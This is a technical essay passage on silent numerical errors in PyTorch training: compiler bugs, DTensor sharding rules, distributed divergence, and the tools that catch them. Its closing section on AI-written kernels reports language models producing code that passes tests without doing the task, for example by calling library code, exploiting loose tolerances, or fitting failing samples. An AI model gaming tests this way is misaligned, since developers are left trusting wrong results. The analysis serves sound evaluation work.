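Li and colleagues illustrate the harm with OLMo, an openly developed language model that they say failed to converge during training because of a bug in torch.compile. The issue they cite has a narrower title, "OLMo in-loop evals change with torch.compile() in 2.7.0". In-loop evaluations test the model at intervals during training, and their scores can change even if the training itself is normal, for example if the compiler miscompiles only the evaluation code. Training may still have failed, but the title isn't evidence that it did.

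To find out whether low scores come from the training run or the compiled evaluation, a tester can load the same saved weights and run the evaluation in eager mode. If the scores return to normal, the weights are probably fine and the error is in the compiled evaluation. If they stay low, the training run needs investigation.

PyTorch (2025) listed silent errors, along with crashes and deadlocks, among the critical faults whose fixes it would accept for the 2.7.1 patch release.

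PyTorch's *maximizing training throughput* reports that engineers at Meta and IBM found mismatches between training runs with and without torch.compile, and that one of the causes involved PyTorch's attention function. After several days of debugging, the engineers trained four versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, one without the compiler and three with it, and compared the loss and the size of the gradients throughout. This comparison covers sequences of operators, in-place updates and repeated calls together, but few contributors could afford it for a single pull request.

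### Finding where two runs diverge

After someone notices a difference, they still have to find the operation that caused it. *Debugging story* describes a language model that produced garbage text when compiled. The developer first ran the captured graph without generating new kernels, then added the stage that prepares the graph for differentiation. Both versions gave correct results, so the error had to be in TorchInductor. PyTorch's tool for reducing a failing model to a small example broke on this one, which left thousands of operations to search.

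DebugMode, which records the operations a program runs, can narrow such a search. PyTorch 2.10 added tensor hashing to it, which calculates a short value from a tensor's contents. A developer can run two versions of a model on the same input and look for the first operation where the hashes differ, which is often the source of the discrepancy. Pawakapan and Yu's tutorial, *DebugMode*, covers both eager and compiled runs and uses stack traces to link an operation to the code that called it.

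The first mismatch may be harmless rounding, so the distance from a float64 result is a better guide to where the serious error begins. Fused kernels may never store some of the intermediate results that eager mode produces, so those results can't be compared.

The choice of hash also matters. In the column-swapping example, the correct output [[2, 2], [10, 10]] and the wrong output [[4, 0], [12, 8]] both sum to 24. A hash that only summed the numbers would be the same for both, but one that also depended on their positions would almost certainly differ.

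Version 2.10 also extended PyTorch's deterministic setting to torch.compile, so compiling the same program twice gives exactly the same operations. This removes one source of false differences between compiled runs. PyTorch's *Printing and Inspecting Tensors Inside torch.compile* (2026) lists tools that print a suspect tensor's values and gradients without splitting the graph. An ordinary Python print statement can split the graph, and the compiler may then generate different kernels that no longer contain the error.

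## Distributed code: sharding rules and errors that need several devices

Some errors occur only when a program runs on several GPUs. The largest models don't fit on one GPU, so training programs split the tensors and the arithmetic across many GPUs, which exchange results over a network. Even if every GPU runs its operators without error, the program can combine their results incorrectly.

### Replicated, sharded and partial tensors

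A distributed program usually runs one process per GPU, and each process has a number, its rank. PyTorch's tensor type for data spread over several devices is DTensor. PyTorch's *torch.distributed.tensor* names three placements, which describe how the pieces on the ranks make up the whole tensor. The vector (4, 6, 8, 10) could lie on two ranks in these ways:

| placement | rank 0 | rank 1 | how to rebuild the vector |
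|---|---|---|---|
| replicated | (4, 6, 8, 10) | (4, 6, 8, 10) | take either copy |
| sharded | (4, 6) | (8, 10) | join the pieces |
| partial | (1, 2, 3, 4) | (3, 4, 5, 6) | add the pieces |

A partial tensor can also stand for the average, minimum or maximum of its pieces.

A collective is an operation in which the ranks exchange and combine data. All-gather joins the pieces of a sharded tensor, and all-reduce adds up the ranks' contributions to a partial tensor and gives every rank the total.

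Partial tensors arise naturally from matrix products. The product of the row (1, 2, 3, 4) and the column (5, 6, 7, 8) is 70. If each rank handles half of the numbers, rank 0 gets 5 + 12 = 17 and rank 1 gets 21 + 32 = 53, and an all-reduce gives both ranks 70. Several small mistakes can spoil this:

| mistake | result |
|---|---|
| the program leaves out the all-reduce | 17 on rank 0 and 53 on rank 1 |
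| it averages the pieces instead of adding them | 35 |
| each rank adds a bias of 1 before the all-reduce | 72 instead of 71 |

The multiplications are correct in all three cases, so gradcheck and the OpInfo tests of matrix multiplication would pass.

*It Takes Two to Entangle* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaling error of this kind at ByteDance. The model contained many small sub-networks, called experts, and its loss included an extra term that penalised overuse of some of them. A later step summed the gradients over all T ranks that shared a layer, so the program should have divided the extra term by T first. It didn't, so the term came out T times too large.

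DTensor is supposed to prevent such mistakes by choosing the collectives itself. Each operator has sharding rules, which list the input placements that let every rank work on its own piece and the output placement that results. For addition, two partial inputs give a partial output, but a partial input can't be added directly to a replicated one, because the all-reduce would count the replicated one once per rank, as with the bias above. If the inputs fit no rule, DTensor first changes their placements to ones that do. An incorrect rule can therefore make a correct program produce wrong results without raising an error.

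### OpInfo samples on four ranks

OpInfo covers part of this code. PyTorch's *test_dtensor_ops.py* takes each operator's sample inputs, distributes them over four ranks in every combination of shardings it supports, and runs the operator on the resulting DTensors. It gathers the result and compares it with the ordinary operator's result. The test runs only on CPUs and only in float32. It also overrides the four constants that determine sample sizes, setting them to 24, 12, 4 and 2 so that most dimensions divide evenly among the ranks.

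Most of the registry didn't pass. In version 2.6, the file lists 374 expected failures and 30 entries to skip. The expected failures include linalg.cross, convolutions and the linear layer that makes up much of a language model. The skipped entries include attention, embedding and matmul, apparently because some samples couldn't be generated with the new sizes. The more basic operator mm, which multiplies two matrices, is on neither list.

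An early run of the same tests had 175 passes, 42 skips and 397 expected failures, according to PyTorch's *enable op db tests by using multithreaded test case*. *SPMD types in TorchTitan* (Pawakapan, 2026) reports that DTensor's operator coverage more than doubled in the year to August 2026, so the list of expected failures has probably become much shorter since version 2.6.

Many of the expected failures are probably harmless. If DTensor has no rule for an operator, it raises an error that the user sees at once. But the expected-failure mark would also hide a wrong number in any sample or sharding of the operator. Requiring a specific "not supported" error for each marked operator would separate missing features from wrong results.

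PyTorch's developers also write some DTensor tests by hand. For example, *test_tensor_ops.py* has one for the operator that makes a tensor contiguous, with a comment that the registry tests don't cover it.

### A validator for sharding rules

Sinha (2026), an engineer at Meta, explained at a PyTorch conference in April that the rules were hard to get right because each operator's function had two jobs. It had to list the valid combinations of placements and discard inefficient ones, so that the search stayed manageable when the devices formed a grid with several dimensions. In the new design, a developer lists only the valid combinations for one dimension, and shared code extends them to the whole grid.

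The short lists are easier to review, and a program can check them. PyTorch's *Strategy validation for DTensor sharding rules* works through each OpInfo sample in four steps:

1. It runs the operator on the full tensors and keeps the result as the reference.
2. It splits the inputs between simulated ranks according to one combination of placements, and runs the operator on each rank's pieces.
3. It combines the outputs in the way that the proposed output placement requires.
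4. It compares the combined output with the reference.

After trying the possible combinations, the validator compares those that worked with DTensor's rules:

| the combination works | DTensor has a rule for it | report | effect on a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | correct | none |
| no | yes | incorrect | possibly a silent error |
| yes | no | possibly missing | possibly extra communication |

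The slides for the talk *Implementing Single-Dim Strategies with Strategy Validator* show a run on argmax, which returns the position of the largest element. The validator tried 384 combinations on 16 samples in 1.87 seconds and found three incorrect rules. One of them treated the largest position returned by any rank as the position of the overall maximum.

Suppose the ranks hold (9, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 5), whose element-by-element maximum is the full vector (9, 3, 5). Its largest element is at position 0, but rank 0 returns position 0 and rank 1 returns position 2, so the rule gives 2. If the full vector is (5, 3, 9), split in the same way, the rule also gives 2, which happens to be right. The validator therefore repeats such tests with the ranks' roles exchanged and with the signs of the inputs reversed.

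### Splitting the number 3

The way the validator splits a number can also hide an error. Suppose DTensor had a rule that the absolute value of a partial tensor is also partial, so that each rank could take the absolute value of its own piece before the pieces are added up. The rule is wrong, because |a| + |b| doesn't equal |a + b| when a and b have opposite signs.

A 60/40 split of 3 gives 1.8 and 1.2. Their absolute values add up to 3, so the wrong rule would pass. The same thing happens with any split whose parts all keep the sign of the original number, however many samples the test uses.

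The validator therefore adds an offset of |x| + 1 to one piece and subtracts it from the other. For x = 3 the offset is 4:

| split | rank 0 | rank 1 | sum | sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 3 | 3 |
| 60/40 with the offset | 5.8 | −2.8 | 3 | 8.6 |

The pieces, 5.8 and −2.8, still add up to 3, but their absolute values add up to 8.6, which exposes the error. For neighbouring elements the offset has the opposite sign. Here that gives pieces of −2.2 and 5.2, and the test also fails. Negation passes with either split because the same rule is correct for it. With the first split, for example, −5.8 + 2.8 = −3.

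### What the validator leaves out

The validator simulates two ranks by default, so it would miss a scaling factor that is always 2 when it should be the number of ranks. It would also miss a stray factor of n − 1 for n ranks, which equals 1 when there are two. Running the command with its option for more ranks set to four would reveal both errors. Wang and colleagues found that two ranks were enough to reveal most of the bugs they studied, so the default is reasonable for accidental errors, though less so for deliberate ones.

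The validator also can't test uneven shards. Suppose a rule computes the mean of a sharded tensor by averaging the ranks' means. This is correct when the shards are equal. But if the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 are split into shards of three and two, the shard means are 2 and 7. Their average is 4.5, while the true mean is 4. The rule would pass the validator on even shards, and the report would omit the uneven case. A hand-written test with five numbers on two ranks would cover it.

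Other omissions come from the choice of operators and samples:

- The validator skips operators that draw random numbers, such as dropout. As on Apple's GPUs, these need tests of their statistical properties.
- By default it skips a sample if the call breaks down into several operators that have sharding rules. An option tests each of them separately.
- It runs the operator on given inputs and doesn't compute gradients, so it doesn't test how the forward and backward passes fit together.

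The reference comes from the same kernel as the simulated results, so the comparison with NumPy is still needed to catch errors in the kernel itself.

The validator also simulates the ranks. It uses a tensor type, described in PyTorch's *LocalTensor Tutorial* (2026), that keeps every rank's piece in a single process. This makes the tests fast and lets them run on a laptop, but they never use the network or the GPU communication library.

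Sinha recommends running the validator before and after changing an operator's rules, and a reviewer can ask for both reports. A new "incorrect" entry in the second report would reveal a wrong rule, whether someone added it by mistake or on purpose, as long as one of the samples triggers the error on evenly divided tensors.

### Copies that drifted apart in BLOOM-176B

Sharding rules don't cover everything a distributed training program does. In 2022, a group led by Hugging Face trained BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, on 384 GPUs for 3.5 months. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a silent error in that run. The error came from DeepSpeed, a separate library that runs on top of PyTorch, so PyTorch's operator tests didn't cover the faulty code.

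The program split large layers across several GPUs, a method called tensor parallelism. It gave every GPU in the group a full copy of the layer-normalisation weights, which are less than 1 percent of the model. The copies start equal and should stay equal, because each should receive the same update.

DeepSpeed's optimizer for bfloat16 training broke this rule through gradient clipping, which scales down the whole gradient when it is too large. For the layers that the program hadn't split, the optimizer clipped the gradient only on the first GPU. Suppose a weight is 1, its gradient is 0.8, the learning rate is 0.01, and clipping should divide the gradient by 4. With plain gradient descent, one step would give:

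| | gradient used | new weight |
|---|---|---|
| first GPU | 0.2 | 0.998 |
| the other GPUs | 0.8 | 0.992 |

Each GPU subtracted and multiplied correctly. The fault was in the optimizer, as with Simon's frozen encoder, but a single GPU would have held only one copy, so the mismatch could not have occurred.

The loss curve looked normal, and the error went unnoticed for 10 days, until BLOOM's developers found it while investigating something else. Jiang and colleagues put the repair time at 4 days in their slides and 12 days in their paper. Otherwise, the error would have surfaced when someone merged the GPUs' pieces into one model, because merging requires a single value for each weight.

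Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small language model and measured how much the loss rose when they merged the diverged copies:

| training steps | validation data | test data |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | +1.14% | +2.74% |
| 4,000 | +3.05% | +4.67% |

The damage grew with training time, though two measurements on one small model can't show how large it would have become in BLOOM.

Gwardys classed this bug as out of scope for a tool that checks one model on one batch. However, a program can check for it directly, with little compute, by comparing the copies of each replicated weight after an update. Any difference is suspicious. The check needs no tolerance, because identical hardware that applies the same update to the same numbers should produce the same bits.

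### Rules learned from working programs

Somebody has to think of such a check before the error occurs. Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck to find rules automatically. It records what happens in working training programs, such as PyTorch's own examples, then looks for rules that hold throughout and infers when each one applies. For example, the rule that would have exposed the BLOOM error holds only for weights that tensor parallelism has not split. TrainCheck then checks the rules while a new program trains.

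Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors from various parts of the training software. TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one training step of the error occurring. It also found six previously unknown bugs in popular training libraries. Developers had confirmed all six and fixed three by the time of the paper.

These results concern errors that break a relation between values or calls. If a bug doubled the gradient on every GPU, the copies would still match. TrainCheck would need another rule to detect the bug, and it couldn't infer that rule from a program that already contained the bug. A deliberate change that affected every rank equally would also leave the copies equal, so the gradients should also be compared with a trusted calculation.

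Before building the tool, Jiang and colleagues examined 88 silent errors with known causes:

| location of the cause | share |
|---|---|
| the user's code | 32% |
| the training framework | 32% |
| mathematical operations | 12% |
| hardware | 12% |
| the compiler | 8% |
| other | 4% |

Operator tests are aimed mainly at the 12 percent of errors in mathematical operations. The shares depend on which errors people reported and explained well enough to include, and they exclude any error that an operator test caught before release.

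### Comparing distributed and sequential models

Wang and colleagues' tool, Entangle, tries to prove that a distributed model computes the same function as its sequential, single-device version, whereas testing can only sample the possible inputs. A user supplies both versions as graphs of operators and states how their inputs correspond. For each operator in the sequential graph, Entangle tries to rebuild the result from tensors in the distributed graph. It may rearrange, join and add up these tensors, but do no other arithmetic.

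Entangle finds these connections using a set of algebraic rules. One rule is that stacking two matrices A₀ and A₁ and multiplying the stack by B gives the same result as multiplying each by B and stacking the products. If Entangle can't rebuild an operator's result, it reports that operator so the developer knows where to look.

A ByteDance bug shows what this can catch. The program divided the input X by rows and should have given every rank all of the weights A. It divided the weights by columns instead. Take X with rows 1 and 2, and A with columns 3 and 4:

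| | calculation | result |
|---|---|---|
| sequential model | every row times every column | [[3, 4], [6, 8]] |
| rank 0 | 1·3 | 3 |
| rank 1 | 2·4 | 8 |

No rank computes the 4 and the 6, so no rearrangement can produce them. In the real program, the intermediate tensors still had the expected sizes, so a check of shapes alone would have missed the bug.

Wang and colleagues reproduced nine real bugs, five from ByteDance and four from open-source projects. The bugs included missing all-reduces, incorrect scaling factors and a wrong position offset. Entangle had found one of them, and developers already knew about the other eight. Checking one layer on two ranks took less than two minutes for each model.

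When Entangle succeeds, it returns the formula that rebuilds the sequential output. The formula is worth inspecting because Entangle could succeed even if the program omitted the final all-reduce. Entangle permits addition, so the formula could add the ranks' outputs, and a reader would see a sum that the program should have computed.

The proof also depends on the algebraic rules, some of which users have to write for specialised kernels. It covers only the graph, so Entangle would miss a kernel that rounds badly or returns a wrong value. It would also miss an error in the sequential version that the distributed version reproduces, because the two would still match. Entangle can also reject a correct program, for example if only one version uses a fused kernel, though Wang and colleagues encountered no false alarms.

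Except for ByteDance's own model, the experiments covered only the forward pass, because PyTorch's graph capture didn't connect it to the backward pass well enough. The researchers also didn't evaluate data parallelism, in which each rank processes different examples, or pipeline parallelism, in which each rank holds different layers. The BLOOM bug was in the optimizer's update, so catching it would require a graph that includes that step.

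*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes two other tools. TTrace runs both versions and compares their intermediate tensors within a tolerance. It can catch a faulty kernel, but only on the inputs it runs. TrainVerify proves that a plan for distributing a model matches the model's mathematical specification.

### Types for distributed tensors

The newest of PyTorch's own checks examines a program during development. TorchTitan, PyTorch's library for training large models, uses a companion package called spmd_types by default for eager training. The programmer writes every collective explicitly and labels how tensors relate across ranks. A type checker runs through the program and raises an error if an operator or collective receives a tensor with the wrong label. The checker can simulate a multi-GPU setup on one device.

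The labels also determine how the gradients relate, as Pawakapan explains:

| label in the forward pass | meaning | label of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| replicate | equal data that the ranks may use differently | partial |
| partial | contributions that the program still has to add | replicate |
| invariant | equal data in equal computations | invariant |
| varying | data that may differ between ranks | varying |

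The difference between "replicate" and "invariant" matters for missing all-reduces. Suppose two ranks have the same weight w, rank 0 multiplies it by 3, rank 1 multiplies it by 5, and the loss is the sum of the two products. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is 8, but the ranks compute 3 and 5, so the program needs an all-reduce to add them. Without it, the ranks would update w differently and their copies would no longer match. If both ranks instead did the same calculation with w, each would already have the complete gradient, and an all-reduce would double it.

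DTensor chose placements for the forward and backward passes separately, which sometimes put the gradient's all-reduce in an unexpected place. In spmd_types, each forward collective determines the matching backward one. For example, converting an invariant tensor to a replicated one leaves the data unchanged in the forward pass but adds an all-reduce in the backward pass.

The checker would catch a missing collective, accidental or deliberate, if the labels were right. It wouldn't catch a gradient that is 1 percent too large, because multiplying by 1.01 leaves the label unchanged. ByteDance's undivided loss term would probably pass for the same reason. Catching these errors requires a numerical comparison with a single-device run.

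The checker is turned off in production runs to avoid slowing training. Any configuration that wasn't checked during development therefore runs unchecked, so it makes sense to run the checker on the exact production settings first. It does not cover pipeline parallelism. DTensor is also still used to store parameters and gradients between computations.

### Checking the run that users will start

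TorchTitan's developers also compare their backends numerically. *Config-Based Sharding and Full DTensor Adoption in TorchTitan* (Huang, 2026) reports that the loss and the size of the gradient were identical to the last bit between an older backend and one that used DTensor throughout, for two model families and every tested combination of parallelism. The developers had fixed wrong reductions of gradients and metrics, including one in gradient clipping, while building the new backend. The identical results show that the new backend computes what the old one did, but the comparison would not detect an error shared by both.

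A reference from outside the framework avoids this problem. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check a training setup before a long run. The system runs each collective on the real machines and compares every rank's result with the exact answer. For example, if eight ranks contribute the numbers 0 to 7, an all-reduce that sums them must give 28 on all eight. This tests the network and the communication library, which simulated ranks leave out.

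Plumbline also runs one training step and compares its gradient g with a float32 gradient g_ref computed on a CPU with the model's original code. For each part of the model, the relative error is

s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of the gradient as a vector. The part fails if s is more than four times the normal noise, which is the larger of two measurements: the difference between two identical runs, and the difference between bfloat16 and float32 in the reference code. If the noise is 1 percent, a gradient that is twice too large fails easily, but one that is 3 percent too large passes. Averaging the signed errors, as in the attention tests, could reveal the smaller error.

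In September and October 2026, Plumbline found 61 problems with five new models on three training frameworks, and 32 of them were silent. Not all of these were numerical errors in distributed code, since Plumbline also checks data preparation, saved weights and software versions.

Exact comparison can reveal much smaller errors. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run on about a thousand GPUs in which a kernel occasionally corrupted a few rows of a gradient on one GPU. This made that GPU's weights incorrect, and at the next step the error spread to the other GPUs in its tensor-parallel group. At step 3,081, the loss differed from that of a correct run by 0.00001. PyTorch's default float32 tolerance for a loss of about 4.5 is about 0.000016, so the difference would have passed. Engineers had spent five days on the problem without finding the cause.

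Like DebugMode, OpGuard compares short fingerprints of tensors to find the first operation at which two runs differ. Users must keep the random seeds, data order and kernel choices the same across runs so that correct runs match. ByteDance has used it to diagnose 20 bugs in production training.

The same comparison can test a change to distributed code if the contributor says that it does not change the arithmetic. The reviewer runs the old and new versions with the same settings, and the first mismatch shows which operation to ask about. A change that adds numbers in a different order will fail this test even if it is correct, so the reviewer has to measure both versions against a more precise calculation.

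## AI-written kernels that pass the OpInfo tests

Most of the errors described so far came from people who wrote code and then used the tests to check it. Some developers now have a language model write a kernel, run the tests, and revise the kernel until it passes. They keep the version that passes, even if it is wrong. These kernels are the closest public evidence of what happens when the purpose of the code is to pass the OpInfo tests.

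### A loop that ends when the tests pass

Meta designs its own AI chips, called MTIA, and each new generation needs kernels for hundreds of PyTorch operators. Hammond, Markosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs*, describe TritorX, a system in which a language model writes these kernels. TritorX aims to cover as many operators as possible and doesn't try to make them fast. For each operator, it works through these steps:

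1. The language model receives the operator's documentation, a list of dtypes and three example kernels. It writes a kernel in Triton and a wrapper, which is Python code that prepares the arguments and starts the kernel.
2. A linter, a program that checks source code against a list of rules, rejects forbidden calls. For example, the code may not hand the calculation to PyTorch's existing operators.
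3. A compiler builds the kernel for MTIA.
4. The test harness runs the kernel on OpInfo's sample inputs and compares each result with the one from PyTorch's CPU kernel.

At the first failure, the model gets an error report and writes a new version. If the result was wrong, the report includes the inputs and outputs of the failing test, along with an instruction not to tailor the kernel to that case. An attempt ends after 15 calls to the model, and each operator gets up to three attempts per run.

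A single run with GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, covered 72.0 percent of the operators. By combining many runs, the researchers obtained kernels that passed all their tests for 481 of 568 operators, or 84.7 percent. There were more than 20,000 tests in total.

A "test" here appears to mean one sample input in one dtype, which makes about 40 tests per operator (eight samples in each of five dtypes). The loop is stricter than PyTorch's test_ops.py in that it checks the values of float16 and bfloat16 results. But the paper describes only this comparison with the CPU, not OpInfo's other templates, such as those for non-contiguous tensors. Float64 isn't among the five dtypes, so gradcheck couldn't run with its default settings.

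The researchers also left out 61 of the 629 operators they started with, namely those that need complex numbers, draw random numbers, or have 900 or more tests.

### The same kernels on inputs from real models

Hammond and colleagues then recorded every operator call during one training step for each of four models. Two were internal recommendation models at Meta, and the others were DLRM, a published recommendation model, and nanoGPT, a small language model. All except nanoGPT ran on real production data. The researchers used the recorded inputs to test the kernels that had already passed OpInfo. When a kernel failed, TritorX revised it using those inputs.

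| model | kernels that passed at first | after revision |
|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT | 80.0% | 100.0% |
| DLRM | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Meta model 1 | 83.8% | 91.9% |
| Meta model 2 | 81.7% | 87.3% |

Between 16 and 20 percent of the kernels that passed every OpInfo test therefore failed on at least one input from a real model. Hammond and colleagues attribute these failures to shapes and other arguments that OpInfo's samples don't include. They don't separate crashes and compiler errors from wrong numbers, so the share of silent errors could be much smaller.

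In slides for a 2026 conference, Hammond and colleagues wrote that the generated operators "worked out of the box" for four production models. That claim is hard to reconcile with the table, unless it refers to later kernels. In the same slides, they concluded that generated kernels "are only as good as their tests" and that testing needs to become much more comprehensive.

### Faults in three published kernels

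The paper's appendix prints the code of three generated kernels. The researchers don't say whether these versions passed every test, but each gives a wrong result for inputs that small random samples would rarely include:

| operator | input | correct result | generated kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| outer | a non-contiguous tensor to hold the result | the tensor receives the result | the tensor stays unchanged |
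| layer_norm | the float32 numbers 10,000 and 10,002 | −1 and 1 | about −316 and 316, or NaN |
| binary_cross_entropy | a prediction of exactly 0 when the answer is 1 | 100 | about 18.4 |

The first fault is the one that froze Simon's encoder. The kernel writes its result to a contiguous copy of the caller's tensor, but the wrapper returns the original tensor, which hasn't changed. PyTorch's test_out template would catch this, so either the loop didn't run that template or this version of the kernel didn't pass.

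Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from each number and divides by the standard deviation. The generated kernel computes the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which is correct in exact arithmetic. For the inputs 10,000 and 10,002, those two quantities are 100,020,002 and 100,020,001, so the variance is 1. But float32 numbers of that size are 8 apart, so both round to 100,020,000 and the variance is computed as 0. The kernel then divides by the square root of 0.00001, a constant that PyTorch adds to avoid dividing by zero. If the chip rounds only once when it multiplies and subtracts, the computed variance is negative and the result is NaN. This error would show up with a sample that has a large mean and a small spread, but not with samples between −9 and 9.

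In the third kernel, the model added 0.00000001 to each prediction so that the logarithm of 0 wouldn't be infinite. PyTorch instead keeps the logarithm from going below −100. The two methods agree closely for ordinary predictions, so the tests would catch the difference only if their samples included an exact 0 or 1.

These look like ordinary programming mistakes, and people make them too. A deliberate change with the same effects would have passed the same comparison with the CPU. Tests with a non-contiguous output, a shifted mean and exact boundary values would catch all three.

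### What BackendBench adds

meta-pytorch's *BackendBench* is a public test suite for kernels that people or language models have written. It swaps the new kernels in for PyTorch's own operators while a program runs, so existing models can use them without changes. It runs the OpInfo tests and another suite of operator tests called FACTO, then adds inputs based on real models and an example training run.

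The real inputs are tensor shapes recorded from popular models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. BackendBench uses them to measure speed, but comparing results on the same shapes can also catch errors that depend on size. Suppose a matrix-multiplication kernel adds up products in blocks of 32 and mistakenly overwrites the running total at each new block. Multiplying 5×5 matrices takes only one block, so the result is correct. When each sum has 64 products, the kernel returns only the second half of the sum, an error that large matrices from a real model would expose.

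The fault in layer_norm depends on the values in the tensor, so testing with shapes alone wouldn't expose it. TritorX's recorded inputs include both shapes and values, so they can expose errors that depend on either, though companies often can't publish production data.

The training run uses the new kernels to train nanoGPT. This tests the backward pass and how the kernels work together. Comparing the forward outputs of single operators tests neither. For example, a gradient with the wrong sign would make the model's error rise. But a falling error, as the GPT-2 failure with FlashAttention showed, is weak evidence that the kernels are correct unless the tester compares it with a run that uses PyTorch's own kernels.

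According to meta-pytorch, a kernel that passes these tests is "likely correct enough to merge". Whether this is true depends partly on how many versions its author tried before one passed.

### KernelBench's weaker test

Much of the 2026 criticism of generated kernels concerns KernelBench, a set of 250 PyTorch tasks from Stanford. Its test is much weaker than OpInfo, so its failures aren't necessarily evidence against OpInfo.

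| | KernelBench | OpInfo samples in TritorX |
|---|---|---|
| inputs | a few random draws of one shape | about 40 per operator, in several shapes |
| dtypes | usually one | five |
| size of tensors | often very large | mostly small |
| linter against borrowed code | no | yes |

When *KernelBench* (2025) appeared, most models got more than 70 percent of their kernels wrong. A later system, described in PyTorch's *KernelFalcon*, passed all 250 KernelBench tasks. The benchmark tests only the forward pass, so even a perfect score doesn't show that gradients are correct.

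Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, call testing "hopelessly inadequate" for such kernels. Their clearest example is KernelBench's softmax task, which has rows of 393,216 random numbers between 0 and 1. Softmax applies exp to each number and divides by the sum of the row. Each exp lies between 1 and 2.718, so the sum is at least 393,216, and no result can exceed

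2.718 / 393,216 ≈ 0.000007

KernelBench allows an absolute error of 0.0001, so a tensor of zeros passes. A kernel that skipped half of the outputs also passed, and so did one that stored every result one position too far to the right.

PyTorch's default float32 tolerance is ten times smaller, but the zeros would still pass. OpInfo's small samples are a stricter test of softmax. The average result in a row of five numbers is 0.2, so a zero fails by a wide margin.

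KernelBench also rejects reasonable kernels. A textbook matrix multiplication, which adds the products from left to right, differed from PyTorch's result by up to 53.5 on a task with about a million products per sum. When Martínez and Sorensen changed only the summation, to a method that tracks the rounding error, the largest difference fell to about 0.03. Five other kernels failed because Triton used TF32 by default, and they passed in full float32.

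*KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) rechecked 716 kernels to find out how often such tests accept bad ones. In the two main collections, 56 to 71 percent of the kernels accepted by six existing tests failed the new audit. Most of these called existing library code for the main calculation, which the audit's rules forbade but the original instructions generally hadn't. Only 4 to 10 percent of the accepted kernels gave wrong results, which is the relevant figure for silent errors. One kernel was correct the first time it ran and wrong the second and third times, so a test that ran it once would have missed the error.

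Audits can also be wrong. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) reports ten measurement errors in 19 experiments. In one case, the checking program reported that every kernel had cheated, although it hadn't tested any. Running a known-good kernel through the whole process exposed four of the ten errors.

### Fuzzing kernels with known bugs

*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) tested whether varied inputs would catch mistakes typical of language models. The experiment used 15 correct kernels and nine with bugs inserted by Sarkar. A fuzzer varied the input shapes, including awkward sizes such as 1, 3 and 1,025, and tested each kernel 30 times in both float32 and float16. The expected results came from a float64 calculation on a CPU, rounded to the kernel's dtype.

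The fuzzer caught all nine faulty kernels and accepted all 15 correct ones. Sarkar then added one more of each kind and repeated the test on five types of GPU, with the same verdicts on all five. These are three of the bugs, with an example of each:

| bug | input | correct result | faulty result |
|---|---|---|---|
| softmax fills unused slots with 0 instead of −∞ | (0, 0, 0) in a block of four slots | 1/3 each | 1/4 each |
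| GELU, an activation function, lacks a factor of 0.5 | 1 | 0.84 | 1.68 |
| LeakyReLU multiplies negative inputs by 0.1 instead of 0.01 | −5 | −0.05 | −0.5 |

The softmax bug's effect depends on the input's shape. A GPU kernel often processes a row in a block whose size is a power of two, and a row of 256 numbers can fill its block exactly. In Sarkar's experiment, the bug caused no failures in ten tests with regular sizes, but six failures in ten tests with boundary sizes.

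Sarkar also ran a simpler test with one fixed shape, which accepted all nine faulty kernels. Its tolerance must have been very loose for some of them. KernelBench allows an error of about 0.0002 for a result of 0.84, and the missing factor in GELU causes an error of 0.84. KernelBench would therefore probably catch several of these bugs, but the experiment is still good evidence for varying the shapes.

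Sarkar didn't run the kernels through OpInfo. OpInfo's samples include negative numbers and rows of five, which don't fill a block of eight, so they would probably expose all three bugs in the table. The perfect score applies only to bugs that Sarkar chose. Kernels written by language models might contain errors that the fuzzer's shapes and values don't trigger.

### Searching until something passes

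Developers who use generated kernels can reasonably reply that OpInfo tests far more cases than KernelBench, that inputs from real models cover the calls users make, and that monitoring in production can catch some of the remaining errors. Many kernels written by people get no more testing than this.

The reply is weaker when the kernel is the result of a long search. If a model makes many attempts against the same tests, a wrong kernel has many chances to pass, and difficult operators suffer most. Suppose 100 operators need kernels. For 50 easy ones, each attempt has a 50 percent chance of being correct and a 1 percent chance of being wrong but passing. For 50 hard ones, both chances are 1 percent. TritorX allows up to 45 model calls per operator in a run, so the table compares one attempt with 45:

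| | one attempt | up to 45 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| operators with a passing kernel | 27 | 80 |
| passing kernels that are wrong | 1 | 16 |
| share of passing kernels that are wrong | 4% | 20% |

The tests are equally strict in both columns. The extra attempts mostly add passes on hard operators, where a passing kernel is as likely to be wrong as correct. These probabilities are invented, and real attempts aren't independent, because the model is given the reason the last one failed. The model may then fix the underlying mistake or change only what the failing sample exposed. Hammond and colleagues found that showing the model the failing test didn't increase overfitting to it.

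A developer can check for this problem by withholding some tests from the system that writes the kernels. The recorded model inputs were new to TritorX when its kernels first ran on them, so the initial pass rates of 80 to 84 percent are fairly good evidence of how well the kernels generalise. The later rates of 87 to 100 percent are weaker evidence, because TritorX had used the same inputs to revise the kernels. Testing the revised kernels on new data would give a better measure of how well they generalise. It would also help to record how many attempts each kernel took, and to test those that needed many attempts more thoroughly.

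Some generated code passes the tests without doing the task. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists recurring ways this happens, such as relying on existing library code instead of writing a new kernel. In *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026), one model had 18 fully correct operators, but only six spent most of their GPU time in code written in the required language. Library code usually gives correct numbers, so relying on it is mainly a problem for a benchmark. Generated code becomes a numerical problem when it depends on a property of the test inputs.

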